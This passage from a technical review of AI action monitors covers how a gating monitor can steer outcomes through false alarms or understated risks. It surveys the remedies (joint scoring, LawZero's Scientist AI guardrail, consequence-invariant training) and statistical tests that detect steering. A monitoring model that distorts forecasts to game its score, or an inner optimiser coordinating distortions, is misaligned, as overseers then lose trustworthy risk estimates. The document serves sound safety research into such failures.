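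A single outcome can't show how uncertain it was, so the estimate needs several comparable cases. If *n* cases with the same forecast *f* end up in the same branch, and a share p̂ of them end in harm, Boeken and colleagues' estimate of the squared error is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in a small sample. If one of ten actions with a forecast of 0.05 causes harm, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075. A squared error can't be negative, but over many such groups the estimates average out to the true squared error. This holds for any sample size, provided each group has at least two cases. Unlike the inverse weights, the method doesn't require the developer to know the probability of each branch.

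Finding comparable cases is the hard part, because database migrations are seldom alike. If the developer treats migrations with risks of 0.04 and 0.16 as repeats and asks for one forecast to cover both, the best answer is 0.10 and both run. Running the same action many times from a saved copy of the system gives closer repeats, but the forecasts then miss any risk that the sandbox doesn't reproduce.

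With a strict gate, a false alarm about the action with a 0.05 risk has an expected loss of zero, the same as an honest forecast, so the monitor gains nothing by steering. The developer still needs some random releases to correct accidental false alarms.

### Making monitors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, proposes scoring forecasters against each other to remove the gain from an easier branch. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average of the others' proper scores, so the results always add up to zero.

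In one of Hudson's examples, patients in an intensive care unit have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. If the forecaster is honest, the unit provides the care and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that the care would raise the risk of death above 90 per cent, the unit withholds it, most of the patients die, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Now suppose the forecaster is scored on the difference between its loss and that of a second forecaster, who also predicts a 90 per cent risk for untreated patients. The difference is zero if the unit withholds care, because both have a loss of 0.09, and it is also zero if both are honest and the unit provides care, so lying does not improve the score.

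Two forecasters might still settle on the same dishonest forecast. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker prevents this by judging each option only by its most favourable forecast. A gate following this rule would use the lower of two monitors' forecasts for the executed branch.

If both monitors report 0.11 for the action with a 0.05 risk, the gate blocks it. Either monitor can switch to 0.05, which opens the gate, and beat the other by 0.0036. If both report 0.05 for the migration with a 0.30 risk, it runs. Either monitor can switch to 0.30 and gain 0.0625 without changing the decision, because the other's 0.05 still opens the gate. In both cases a monitor scores better by reporting the true risk, so neither pair of false reports is an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no monitor can improve its score by changing only its own report.

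Hudson proves in general that if at least two forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes its preferred option, the forecasts for that option are honest, and no forecaster gains by lying about the other options. Unlike the utility score, this score does not require information about which outcomes are good. Hudson also proves that no other kind of score can achieve this result without that information, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

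Competition limits exaggeration even about blocked actions. If both monitors report 0.90 for the migration, one can lower its report to 0.10, get the migration executed and win by 0.32, because 0.10 is much closer to the truth. Any report above 0.50 is open to this attack. But the attack gets a dangerous action executed by understating its risk. The threat alone is enough to deter perfectly rational monitors from exaggerating, but monitors that are still learning might carry out the attack.

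Using the lower forecast is also risky, because one mistaken monitor can open the gate. Averaging the forecasts also works when there are exactly two forecasters and the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. To get honest forecasts for some of the rejected options too, the decision-maker can choose at random among only those options that would be acceptable if the truth were known. Chen and colleagues' method, by contrast, requires a chance of taking even the worst option.

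### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the action with the best forecast. Hudson trained models to forecast the outcomes using the logarithmic score. Unlike ordinary training, this took account of each forecast's effect on the decision, so it directly rewarded steering.

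The first experiment compared three ways of training:

- With no remedy, models became the most accurate about the actions that the decision-maker took, because they influenced it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early.
- In the "exact" version of joint scoring, each model competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. Accuracy improved on both measures, and the decision-maker's results kept getting better.
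- In the other version, the same model produced two slightly different forecasts, because training randomly switched off parts of the network. The results were very similar to those of the exact version.

The differences between joint scoring and no remedy were statistically significant. They persisted when Hudson changed the decision rule, used the Brier score, added competitors or first trained the models on historical data.

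A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition with an identical copy reduced steering about as much as removing the forecast's effect on the decision from training. This makes sense because identical copies always score equally, so neither can gain an advantage by changing the decision. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster and left less steering than removing the effect, but its improvement over competition between identical copies was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that when forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate forecaster gains an advantage if its action is chosen, because this exposes the other's errors.

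The experiments show that these networks learn to steer when training rewards it directly, and that competition can prevent or undo this. The experiments involved no language models or gates. The competing forecasts also came from the same network, so the results don't cover rivals with very different knowledge.

### When one monitor knows more

Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters have the true probabilities, and whether they would still report honestly if each had private information is unresolved. Suppose one monitor correctly estimates an action's risk as 0.05 if executed and 0.02 if blocked, while its rival has no information and always reports 0.50. The rival's expected Brier loss is 0.25 in either case. The informed monitor's expected loss is lower than the rival's by about 0.20 if the action runs and by about 0.23 if the gate blocks it. A false alarm that gets the action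 blocked therefore benefits the informed monitor exactly as much as it would with no rival.

Using two copies of one model, as in the experiments, makes their knowledge nearly equal, but the copies also share mistakes. If neither has learned that a library deletes temporary tables, both will predict that a migration using it is safe, and both will score zero when it destroys data. A rival trained on different data is more likely to detect the problem, but the two models' knowledge is also more likely to be unequal, which lets a model raise its score by steering.

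### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer must observe | Main cost | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle, real execution | Outcomes of a random sample of ungated actions | Harm from dangerous actions, and unused data | Noise from the small sample |
| Counterfactual oracle, sandbox | Results of trial runs | Building and running a faithful copy | Underestimates of harms that the copy doesn't reproduce |
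| Holtman's planning model | Enough past data to predict ungated actions | A world model that designers can edit | Wrong guesses about cases with no data |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Outcomes after the gate has acted | Loss of explanations | False alarms |
| Random release with inverse weights | Outcomes of released actions and their exact release probabilities | Harm from released actions | Noise, greatest where releases are rarest |
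| Utility score | The value of each outcome | Specifying values, and giving the monitor a stake in results | Inaccurate probabilities behind good decisions |
| Divergence score | Several comparable cases in the same branch | Finding or creating repeats | Unchecked forecasts for the other branch |
| Joint scoring | Outcomes after the gate has acted, and rival forecasts | Running at least two monitors | Shared mistakes, and steering when one monitor knows more |

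The choice between random release and repeated sandbox runs should depend on the size and reversibility of the harm. For customer records with good backups, random release gives the most direct evidence and can correct false alarms about actions that a strict gate would always block. For a migration of a live database, repeated sandbox runs are safer. The developer can adjust the forecasts for losses that the sandbox is known to miss, but not for losses nobody has thought of.

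Some actions, such as one that might disable a hospital's systems, must never run when the forecast is high. They can't be released at random in those cases, so their real outcomes can never be observed. Rival monitors can't expose each other's exaggerations by getting the action executed, and a divergence score has no executed cases to use. Changing the score can remove a reason to distort the forecast, but the forecast's accuracy has to come from what the monitor learned elsewhere.

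## Scientist AI, a guardrail trained without feedback from its effects

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a monitor with no incentive to steer the behaviour it predicts. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues outlined it in 2025. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal that year, has since worked out the theory, mainly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Unlike the remedies described so far, which change how a developer scores live forecasts, LawZero's design does not score them, so the results of a forecast never count for or against the predictor that made it.

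A neural network called the predictor only estimates probabilities. An outer program, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, queries the predictor and controls how its answers are used. The Scaffold includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor's estimates of harm to determine what to let through. If the system needs goals, developers write them into the Scaffold, where other people can read them.

### Training towards a posterior

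The predictor estimates the probability of a statement y given a context x, and its estimates should match a Bayesian posterior. The prior gives some weight to every causal model of the world that the system can express, and more to models with shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to the recorded data, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

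Suppose there are only two models of an agent's bulk edits, with equal prior weights. One puts the harm rate at 0.20 and the other at 0.02. If the dataset records ten edits and no harm, the weights become about 0.12 and 0.88, and the posterior probability that the next edit causes harm is about 0.04. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero, stresses that the predictor would average over the two models in this way and not look for an experiment to decide between them.

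Nobody can carry out this calculation for every possible causal model, so training approximates it. The training loss is zero only if every answer equals the posterior, which depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset.

People and AI agents write most text for a purpose, and some of it is false, so LawZero's data pipeline records direct measurements and proven results as facts and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. If an agent writes "I have backed up the tables", the dataset records that the agent wrote this, and the predictor has to infer whether a backup exists. A monitor needs this distinction because the agent it monitors writes much of the evidence. LawZero also expects this distinction to stop the predictor from imitating the goals of the people whose writing it learns from. For the same reason, the full design starts from a network with random weights instead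 of an existing language model.

### Forecasts as interventions

The predictor must also predict the effects of its own forecasts. The paper therefore distinguishes Q(y | x), the predictor's estimate, from Q̃(y | x), the number the outer program releases. To get the predictor's estimate of what would happen if q were released, the program adds do(Q̃(y | x) = q) to its query. The predictor then treats the released forecast as if an engineer had typed it in, so the forecast changes its estimates of what happens next but is not evidence about the past.

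LawZero's researchers suggest teaching this with toy cases in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. They also require that no training signal pass back through a released forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training the predictor to estimate how probable an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, regardless of the answer it would really give. They say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

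Part of the difficulty for a monitor is again that blocked actions produce no outcomes to learn from. The theory assumes that the causal mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past, so the predictor can reuse what it has learned about them. This assumption is reasonable for physics but less certain for an agent that its developer has recently upgraded.

### Comparing harm with and without a release

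Before the program releases a forecast, the guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm H twice, once if the forecast goes out and once if the program withholds it. It then calculates

Δ = logit(risk if released) − logit(risk if withheld),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. A negative result counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the program returns "no prediction" instead of the forecast.

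LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the procedure's chance of success at 55 per cent, and the chance that releasing this answer leads to harm at 30 per cent. Suppose the chance of harm without an answer is 5 per cent. The log-odds are −0.85 with the answer and −2.94 without it, so Δ is about 2.10. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to 2.7. This answer would multiply them by about 8, so the guardrail withholds it.

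The same comparison works for an agent's actions. The migration has a risk of 0.30 if executed and 0.02 if blocked, so Δ is 3.04 and the guardrail blocks it. The payroll job is far more likely to be late if blocked, so Δ is zero and the job runs.

Measuring risk in log-odds makes the guardrail much stricter about rare harms than about common ones. Raising a risk from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a Δ of 2.30, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.35 gives only 0.23, although the second change adds more than 50 times as much risk. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail stops the first and allows the second. This makes sense for catastrophes, where a tenfold increase matters even when the risk is low. A developer worried about lost data would probably want an absolute limit as well.

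The comparison also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. When the guardrail controls an agent, the developer has to provide a safe default for it to fall back on.

### Choosing among forecasts that would come true

A released forecast can influence the event it is about even if it causes no harm. LawZero's researchers therefore want it to satisfy a consistency condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

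This is the fixed-point condition with the predictor's estimate in place of the true rate, so it too can have one solution, several or none. The outer program, not the predictor, selects among them using criteria that the developer has stated and auditors can check.

If several forecasts are consistent, the program may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the agent that loses its test environment after a high forecast, both 0.05 and 0.40 are consistent, so the program would release 0.05. Fornasiere and colleagues had earlier suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the most uncertain forecast, the program would release 0.40, and harm would be eight times as common as with 0.05.

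If no forecast satisfies the condition, the program may release one that comes close. For the gated migration, a forecast of 0.10 opens the gate and misses the resulting rate of 0.30 by 0.20. A forecast just above 0.10 closes the gate and misses the resulting rate of 0.02 by about 0.08, so the program would release that forecast, which is also the one that scores best for a monitor that steers. Suppose instead that the action's risk is 0.15, which is still too high to allow. A forecast of 0.10 then misses by 0.05, so the program would release it and the action would run. If the gate is the same and the alternative is equally safe, choosing the closest forecast allows every action with a risk between 0.10 and 0.18.

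The guardrail itself avoids this problem because it estimates the risk of each branch separately. The problem arises if a developer applies an ordinary threshold to the single released number.

The design therefore moves the choice between possible futures from the network to the outer program. This is an improvement because an auditor can read a line of code that selects the less harmful forecast, but can't tell from a network's weights how it would choose. Someone still has to write that line, though, and predicted harm won't always determine which forecast to select. If voters like to back the winner, for example, a poll might prove correct whether it gave a candidate 45 or 55 per cent. Neither result is a specified harm, so the program's tie-breaking rule would decide the election, and auditing the rule would reveal this influence but not reduce it.

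Auditing the program also doesn't check the estimates it relies on. If the predictor is wrong about which forecast leads to less harm, the program will follow its rule correctly and still release the more harmful one.

### Consequence-invariant training

LawZero illustrates the danger with the example of a footballer who predicts Brazil's World Cup results while playing for Brazil. The footballer can be right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that a predictor gains nothing by making its own predictions come true.

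Informally, training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether actual, predicted or desired. Training may still score the predictor on questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own forecasts, as long as the score depends only on how well the answer matches the posterior.

LawZero's researchers sketch one way to build this. They split the loss into a part for explaining past data and a part for predicting future consequences, with a stop-gradient between them, so errors in predicting the future can't change how the predictor explains past data. They have not shown that this design satisfies the formal version of the requirement.

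The formal version uses shuffles of the future. Imagine a list of every possible world, each with a complete history. A shuffle σ matches each world with one that has the same past, in a way that leaves all prior probabilities unchanged. The simplest shuffle swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

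so it gives the same answer after the shuffle has relabelled the events in the question. A training objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor with its answers relabelled in the same way. A training process is invariant if it is just as likely to make the relabelled version of any update as the original.

Suppose that two predictors are equally accurate, but the training objective scores the first higher because its forecasts lead to more heads. If we swap the labels "heads" and "tails", the second predictor's forecasts lead to more heads, so the same objective now scores the second higher. The objective therefore isn't invariant to relabelling the outcomes.

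The posterior passes this test for every shuffle. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also passes, so passing is no evidence of accuracy. The requirement applies to the training process because a network with random initial weights would itself almost certainly fail the test.

### The random walk

The paper's main example is a number that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each move, the system releases a probability that the step will be to the right, and if that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the number toward any position while staying perfectly calibrated.

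The shuffle in this example swaps left and right, so a consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts at opposite positions, such as −5 and +5, must add up to 1. Its forecast at zero must be 0.50.

| Position | Forecast that steers towards +10 | Forecast that steers towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| +5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Steering towards +10 breaks both rules. A predictor that pushes right at +5 would have to push left equally strongly at −5, so it can't guide the number to +10 from both sides of zero. The same reasoning excludes every other single target except zero.

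A predictor could satisfy both rules while holding the number near zero indefinitely, because zero is its own mirror image. It could also satisfy them by pushing the number towards +10 when it is positive and towards −10 when it is negative, because each push has a matching one on the other side of zero. Which target the number approached would then depend on chance.

A second version of the example removes this exception by arranging the positions in a ring and shifting the starting point by a random amount after deployment. Every position then has equally likely counterparts, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them.

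How much protection the symmetry gives depends on how many equally probable counterparts an outcome has, and on whether the predictor's language can describe them. LawZero's researchers call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. It matters for a monitor because a harmful outcome and its safe alternative are rarely equally probable. A shuffle has to preserve probabilities, so it can't swap a 0.30 chance of data loss with the 0.70 chance that the data survives. For outcomes like these, the informal ban on rewarding consequences provides more of the protection than the symmetry does. How the two versions of the requirement relate is still an open question.

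### The safety bound

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that training starts and ends safely, because a random network is too incoherent to pursue a goal and an exact copy of the posterior has none. They worry about the capable but still imperfect predictors in between. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

A predictor is dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit that the designer has chosen. The comparison is with a system that never releases anything. To state the theorem, the researchers sort predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. At every step of training,

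P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by no more than 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a billion. If C could be as large as a trillion, the upper limit on that probability would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

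The proof takes only a few lines, which add up the bands. It is harder to show that C and R are small, and the paper gives arguments for this but no proof.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite and training reaches only predictors that were possible at the start |
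| R is small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires |
| C is small | Argued from the absence of any reward for consequences |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and in need of checking for each deployment |

The argument about R concerns harms that need many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. The guardrail has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction to let this happen. If each error independently had a probability of 0.01, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The researchers say this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

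Unless the errors are independent, however, the number gives little information about R. One mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. As acknowledged in an appendix, dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors that matter tend to occur together in ways that the loss hardly penalises.

The theorem also doesn't cover the migration, where a single forecast that is too low is enough to lose the data. The paper excludes harms that one honest mistake can cause and focuses on events such as an AI system escaping human oversight.

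Safety behind the guardrail has to be assumed separately, because small effects can add up. Suppose that each of 100 forecasts raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Each increase is far below a threshold of 1, but together they could raise a risk from 0.001 to 0.13. LawZero's researchers suggest limiting the total risk that each deployment can add, and leave the details to later work.

### Objections to the theory

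An inner optimiser is a process inside a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. One could emerge in the predictor even though training never rewarded that goal. The researchers reply that it would have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, which would either raise the loss or show up in the system's explanations for its forecasts. Training must also include a minimum share of safety questions so that these distortions affect the loss.

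This reply is less convincing than it seems, because a single goal would coordinate the distortions automatically, and they could be rare enough to add very little loss. The theorem still covers inner optimisers, since R counts every dangerous predictor, whatever makes it dangerous. But arguing that R is small then requires showing that such networks are rare among accurate ones, and nobody has measured that. The paper also concedes that a network may hold beliefs that its explanations can't express.

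Another objection concerns later training runs, because LawZero allows the results of deployment to enter the next predictor's dataset as ordinary observations. Like other periodic retraining on logs, this doesn't in itself favour forecasts because of the effects they have.

Selection between runs is harder to rule out. The requirement forbids LawZero from choosing among saved versions by their accuracy after deployment. But a customer comparing guardrails from several suppliers would buy the one with the best live record, and suppliers would then copy whatever produced it. Over several generations, this would reward side effects that improve the record, including those of false alarms, even if no training run broke the rule.

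The prior raises a deeper problem, because both the posterior and the set of permitted shuffles depend on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses an extreme case, a prior that favours shorter computer programs. Some short programs might describe worlds containing intelligent agents, and those agents might make accurate predictions until a false one served their purposes. LawZero's researchers answer that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent. If that model became influential, they expect it would appear in the system's explanations and raise the estimates of harm.

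That answer works if the model predicts the harm. A model that predicts safety just before a disaster would lower the estimate instead. The theorem wouldn't reveal this error, because it defines danger by the posterior's own probabilities. If nothing in the data points to a hazard, the exact posterior will miss it and, by that definition, still count as safe.

The researchers also admit that the formal requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". To show a violation, a tester has to find a shuffle that moves the relevant events, then show that the predictor or its training treats the shuffled and unshuffled versions differently. The researchers hope to write an objective that satisfies the requirement by construction. An auditor could check the informal requirement more easily, by confirming that the developer fixed the dataset before training and never used live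 results to choose a version of the predictor. That would give evidence about how the developer trained the predictor, but not about what it learned.

Experiments could refute the claim that R is small, for example if adversarial testing found many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but they couldn't establish it, because a search can miss such predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, accordingly describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

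### Doubts about practicality and timing

Most independent criticism concerns the 2025 design. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that nobody can identify the correct causal model from observations without making assumptions or taking actions. It concludes that a system that never experiments will fall behind systems that do. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes.

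The objection is more serious for discovering new science than for monitoring. A dataset can include experiments that other people have run. A developer who releases a few blocked actions at random is running the kind of experiment a monitor needs, and the next predictor could learn from the results. It would still matter if the monitor fell behind, because an agent that understands a system much better than its monitor does can propose harmful actions that the monitor fails to recognise.

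When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, critics were also saying that the approach might not work in practice, and that matching the leading models would cost so much that Scientist AI could arrive too late. Bengio said that the design can reuse most existing techniques and data. But LawZero had raised only about $35 million, and a version as large as the leading models would need billions. Wiblin also doubted that honest prediction would make a system more capable, because if it did, AI companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

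Bengio argued that with the stakes so high, it would be irrational not to try a promising approach alongside the others, even without confidence that it will succeed. He also expects a guardrail to be useful early, because it can monitor agents that other companies have built.

LawZero published the mathematics in July 2026 and proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind it, but does not appear to have reported any results from them. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

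## How to detect a monitor that steers

Suppose a developer expects a monitor to block about 50 of every 1,000 actions, and it blocks 200. The monitor may be steering, it may have learned from too few cases, or the agent may have improved since the last retraining. The developer can't tell which from the logs, because they don't record what the blocked actions would have done.

Steering requires three things that a developer can check separately. The monitor's forecasts must change what happens, its errors must favour outcomes that are easy to predict, and those errors must depend on the link between its forecasts and its score.

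### Does the forecast change what happens?

The most direct check is to withhold some forecasts at random. The monitor still assesses every action, but when a forecast is above the threshold, the software randomly decides whether the gate blocks the action or lets it run. The difference in harm rates between these two groups is the effect of acting on the forecast. Comparing actions with high and low forecasts wouldn't measure this effect, since more dangerous actions get higher forecasts anyway.

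In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) use a more drastic version, in which they replace predictions with coin tosses and test whether the outcomes after a prediction of 0 differ from those after a prediction of 1. This doesn't require a trained model. But a gate that followed coin tosses would let through half of the dangerous actions and block half of the harmless ones, whereas withholding affects only the actions the gate would have stopped.

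The number of cases needed depends on the two harm rates, p₁ and p₂. For a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (its power), each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases.

| Harm rate, forecast withheld | Harm rate, forecast applied | Cases per group | Harms expected in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
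| 30% | 2% | about 23 | 7 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | 70 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 | 70 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | about 235,000 | 70 |

To show that a gate halves the rate of some harm, a developer has to let that harm happen about 70 times, roughly 23 more than if the gate had handled every case. When a harm is ten times rarer, the trial needs ten times as many cases, so the number of harms stays about the same. Allowing that many may be acceptable for misfiled records but not for destroyed databases. At 100 marked actions a day, the trial in the last row would also take about 13 years.

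Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives about 1,135 cases per group for detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 1 per cent. With groups of that size, an average trial only just reaches significance, so about half of trials would miss the effect. Doubling the group size gives roughly 80 per cent power.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's trial on real data shows how easily a test can miss a weak effect. They used data from an online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random positions on its pages, treating the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full records showed an effect in the men's data but not in the women's. In random samples of 100,000 from the men's data, the test found the effect only 52 per cent of the time. Page position is a rough substitute for a forecast, but they knew of no dataset built to study such effects.

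Randomising only the actions the monitor has marked for blocking reduces the sample needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 50 of which have a 0.30 risk, an honest monitor's gate lowers the overall harm rate from 3.05 to 1.65 per cent. Detecting that difference by comparing all actions takes about 1,800 actions per group, because most of them would have run anyway. Comparing only the marked actions takes about 23 per group.

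An average can also hide large effects. Suppose blocking lowers the risk from 0.30 to 0.02 for half of the marked actions, which are migrations, and raises it from 0.12 to 0.40 for the other half. The average harm rate is 0.21 with or without blocking, so the trial shows no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that their test can't rule out an effect that varies between cases. Comparing blocked and unblocked actions within each class would reveal both effects, but each class then needs its own sample.

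If the harm rates differ, the agent may have responded to the forecast's content or only to the interruption. Zhao and colleagues separated these effects by altering the feedback while the real verdict still controlled the gate. A similar experiment can check whether the agent reacts to the number itself, which would violate the condition for correct conditional forecasts. For example, the agent described earlier checks its work only if it sees a forecast of at least 0.05. The developer could keep the gate open and randomly show the agent either 0.04 or 0.08. The harm rate would be 0.08 when the agent sees 0.04, and 0.04 when it sees 0.08. About 550 migrations per group would be enough to detect the difference.

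Where withholding forecasts is impractical, making small random changes to them can partly substitute for it. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) add noise to a live model's predictions and measure whether it affects the model's next predictions. Because the noise is random, it can affect the next prediction only through the world's response to the last one. They tested the method on a search engine's classifier, using historical logs with artificial feedback added, and the response curve they estimated roughly matched the feedback they had added.

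If an agent can see a monitor's forecasts, adding a little random noise to them would show whether a slightly higher forecast changes the risk of what the agent proposes next. This test needs no recorded harms. If successive forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a fifth of the noise carries over to the next forecast, about 4,900 pairs of successive forecasts would be enough to detect the effect. But such small noise changes the gate's decision only when a forecast is already close to the blocking threshold, so the test can't measure the effect of blocking a migration with a forecast of 0.30.

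These experiments show only that the monitor can steer. An honest monitor with an effective gate would produce the same results.

### Measuring the errors of a monitor in use

To find out whether a monitor's errors favour predictable outcomes, a developer first has to measure the errors, but successful blocking distorts AUC and other measures of accuracy. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, doctors prevent the low blood pressure that a model predicts, so the model appears to have exaggerated the risk.

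*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated hospital models whose real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the models' apparent sensitivity, the share of bad outcomes they had flagged, was about 40 per cent below its true value. Their apparent positive predictive value, the share of alerts followed by a bad outcome, was about 65 per cent too low.

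Ansari and colleagues' correction adds back the harm that treatment prevented. If 2 per cent of the migrations a gate blocks still lose data, and blocking lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, then 30 per cent would have lost data without the gate. Ansari and colleagues argue that hospitals can often estimate a treatment's effect once and reuse the estimate. This is harder for a gate, because blocking removes the outcomes needed to estimate its effect.

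*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of tracking a model's accuracy when clinicians act on its forecasts. The example model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment after five days. Clinicians tend to arrange follow-up for higher-risk patients, so those without it are at lower risk than average, and forecasts that they will stay out of hospital look more reliable than they are.

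An invented example shows the bias and how to correct it. Suppose the model marks 1,000 patients as safe without follow-up. Without it, half have a 5 per cent risk of returning to hospital and half have a 25 per cent risk, so 85 per cent would stay out if nobody had follow-up. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 20 per cent of the safer half and 80 per cent of the riskier half. That leaves 400 safer patients and 100 riskier ones without follow-up, and 91 per cent of these 500 stay out of hospital. Inverse weighting counts each of the 400 as 1.25 patients and each of the 100 as 5, which brings the figure back to 85 per cent.

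Calculating the weights requires the probability of each decision. If the hospital randomises the decision, it knows this probability exactly. Otherwise it has to estimate the probability from records, which requires the same assumptions as exact corrections for selective labels. One of these assumptions is that similar patients always have some chance of either decision. Feng and colleagues note that this is less likely to hold the more accurate the model is.

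They tested three standards, each with ordinary and with randomised treatment decisions:

- The model's predictive values stay above a set level on average.
- They stay above a set level within each of several chosen subgroups.
- The forecasts are not overconfident for any subgroup, meaning closer to 0 or 1 than the true rate. This check compares each forecast for the treatment given with what happened, so it needs no weights.

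Each standard has a chart that adds up the shortfalls over time and triggers an alarm when the sum passes a limit. The limit keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 10 per cent. A developer who ran an independent test at the 5 per cent level every week would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

In the simulations, patients' risks suddenly changed by 10 or 20 percentage points, for all patients or for a subgroup, and either with follow-up or without it. A chart that ignored clinicians' decisions was the fastest to detect changes that affected all patients, but only because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped on deployment. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for clinicians' decisions, the overconfidence check was consistently the most powerful. Randomisation sped up detection when the change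 affected patients with follow-up, who were otherwise less common, and slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up. Randomisation made little difference to the overconfidence check.

The overconfidence check without randomisation would be a poor way to find a monitor that steers, although Feng and colleagues conclude that it is a reasonable choice for their hospital. If the monitor reports 0.11 for an action with a 0.05 risk, its forecast is closer to one half than the truth, so the check would pass it even if the action ran. With a strict gate, the action never runs, so there is no outcome to check. The simulated clinicians usually followed the model but not always, so there were still some outcomes of both kinds. A developer looking for false alarms needs a check that detects errors in both directions and some released actions to apply it to.

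Released outcomes will be scarce, but theorists have begun to work out how much can be inferred from them. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a central limit theorem for predictions that change their own data, which allows confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. It also shows how to narrow those intervals by combining a small set of known outcomes with a much larger set of machine-learning predictions. A developer might have a similar mixture of a few released actions and many blocked ones that another model has assessed.

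### Do the errors favour predictable outcomes?

The earlier analysis of scoring rules implies that a steering monitor's forecasts should show certain patterns, but no study appears to have looked for them in a deployed monitor.

One sign of steering is that forecasts bunch just above the threshold of 0.10. If the monitor gives a single forecast for a dangerous action with a safe alternative, that forecast scores best just above the threshold. Many forecasts should therefore fall at 0.101 or 0.11 and very few at 0.30 or 0.60, even though the true risks vary widely. Bunching is less likely if the monitor forecasts each branch separately, because a false alarm of 0.99 then scores as well as one of 0.11. It should return if the developer releases some blocked actions and scores them without weights, because 0.99 then scores far worse than 0.11 on every release.

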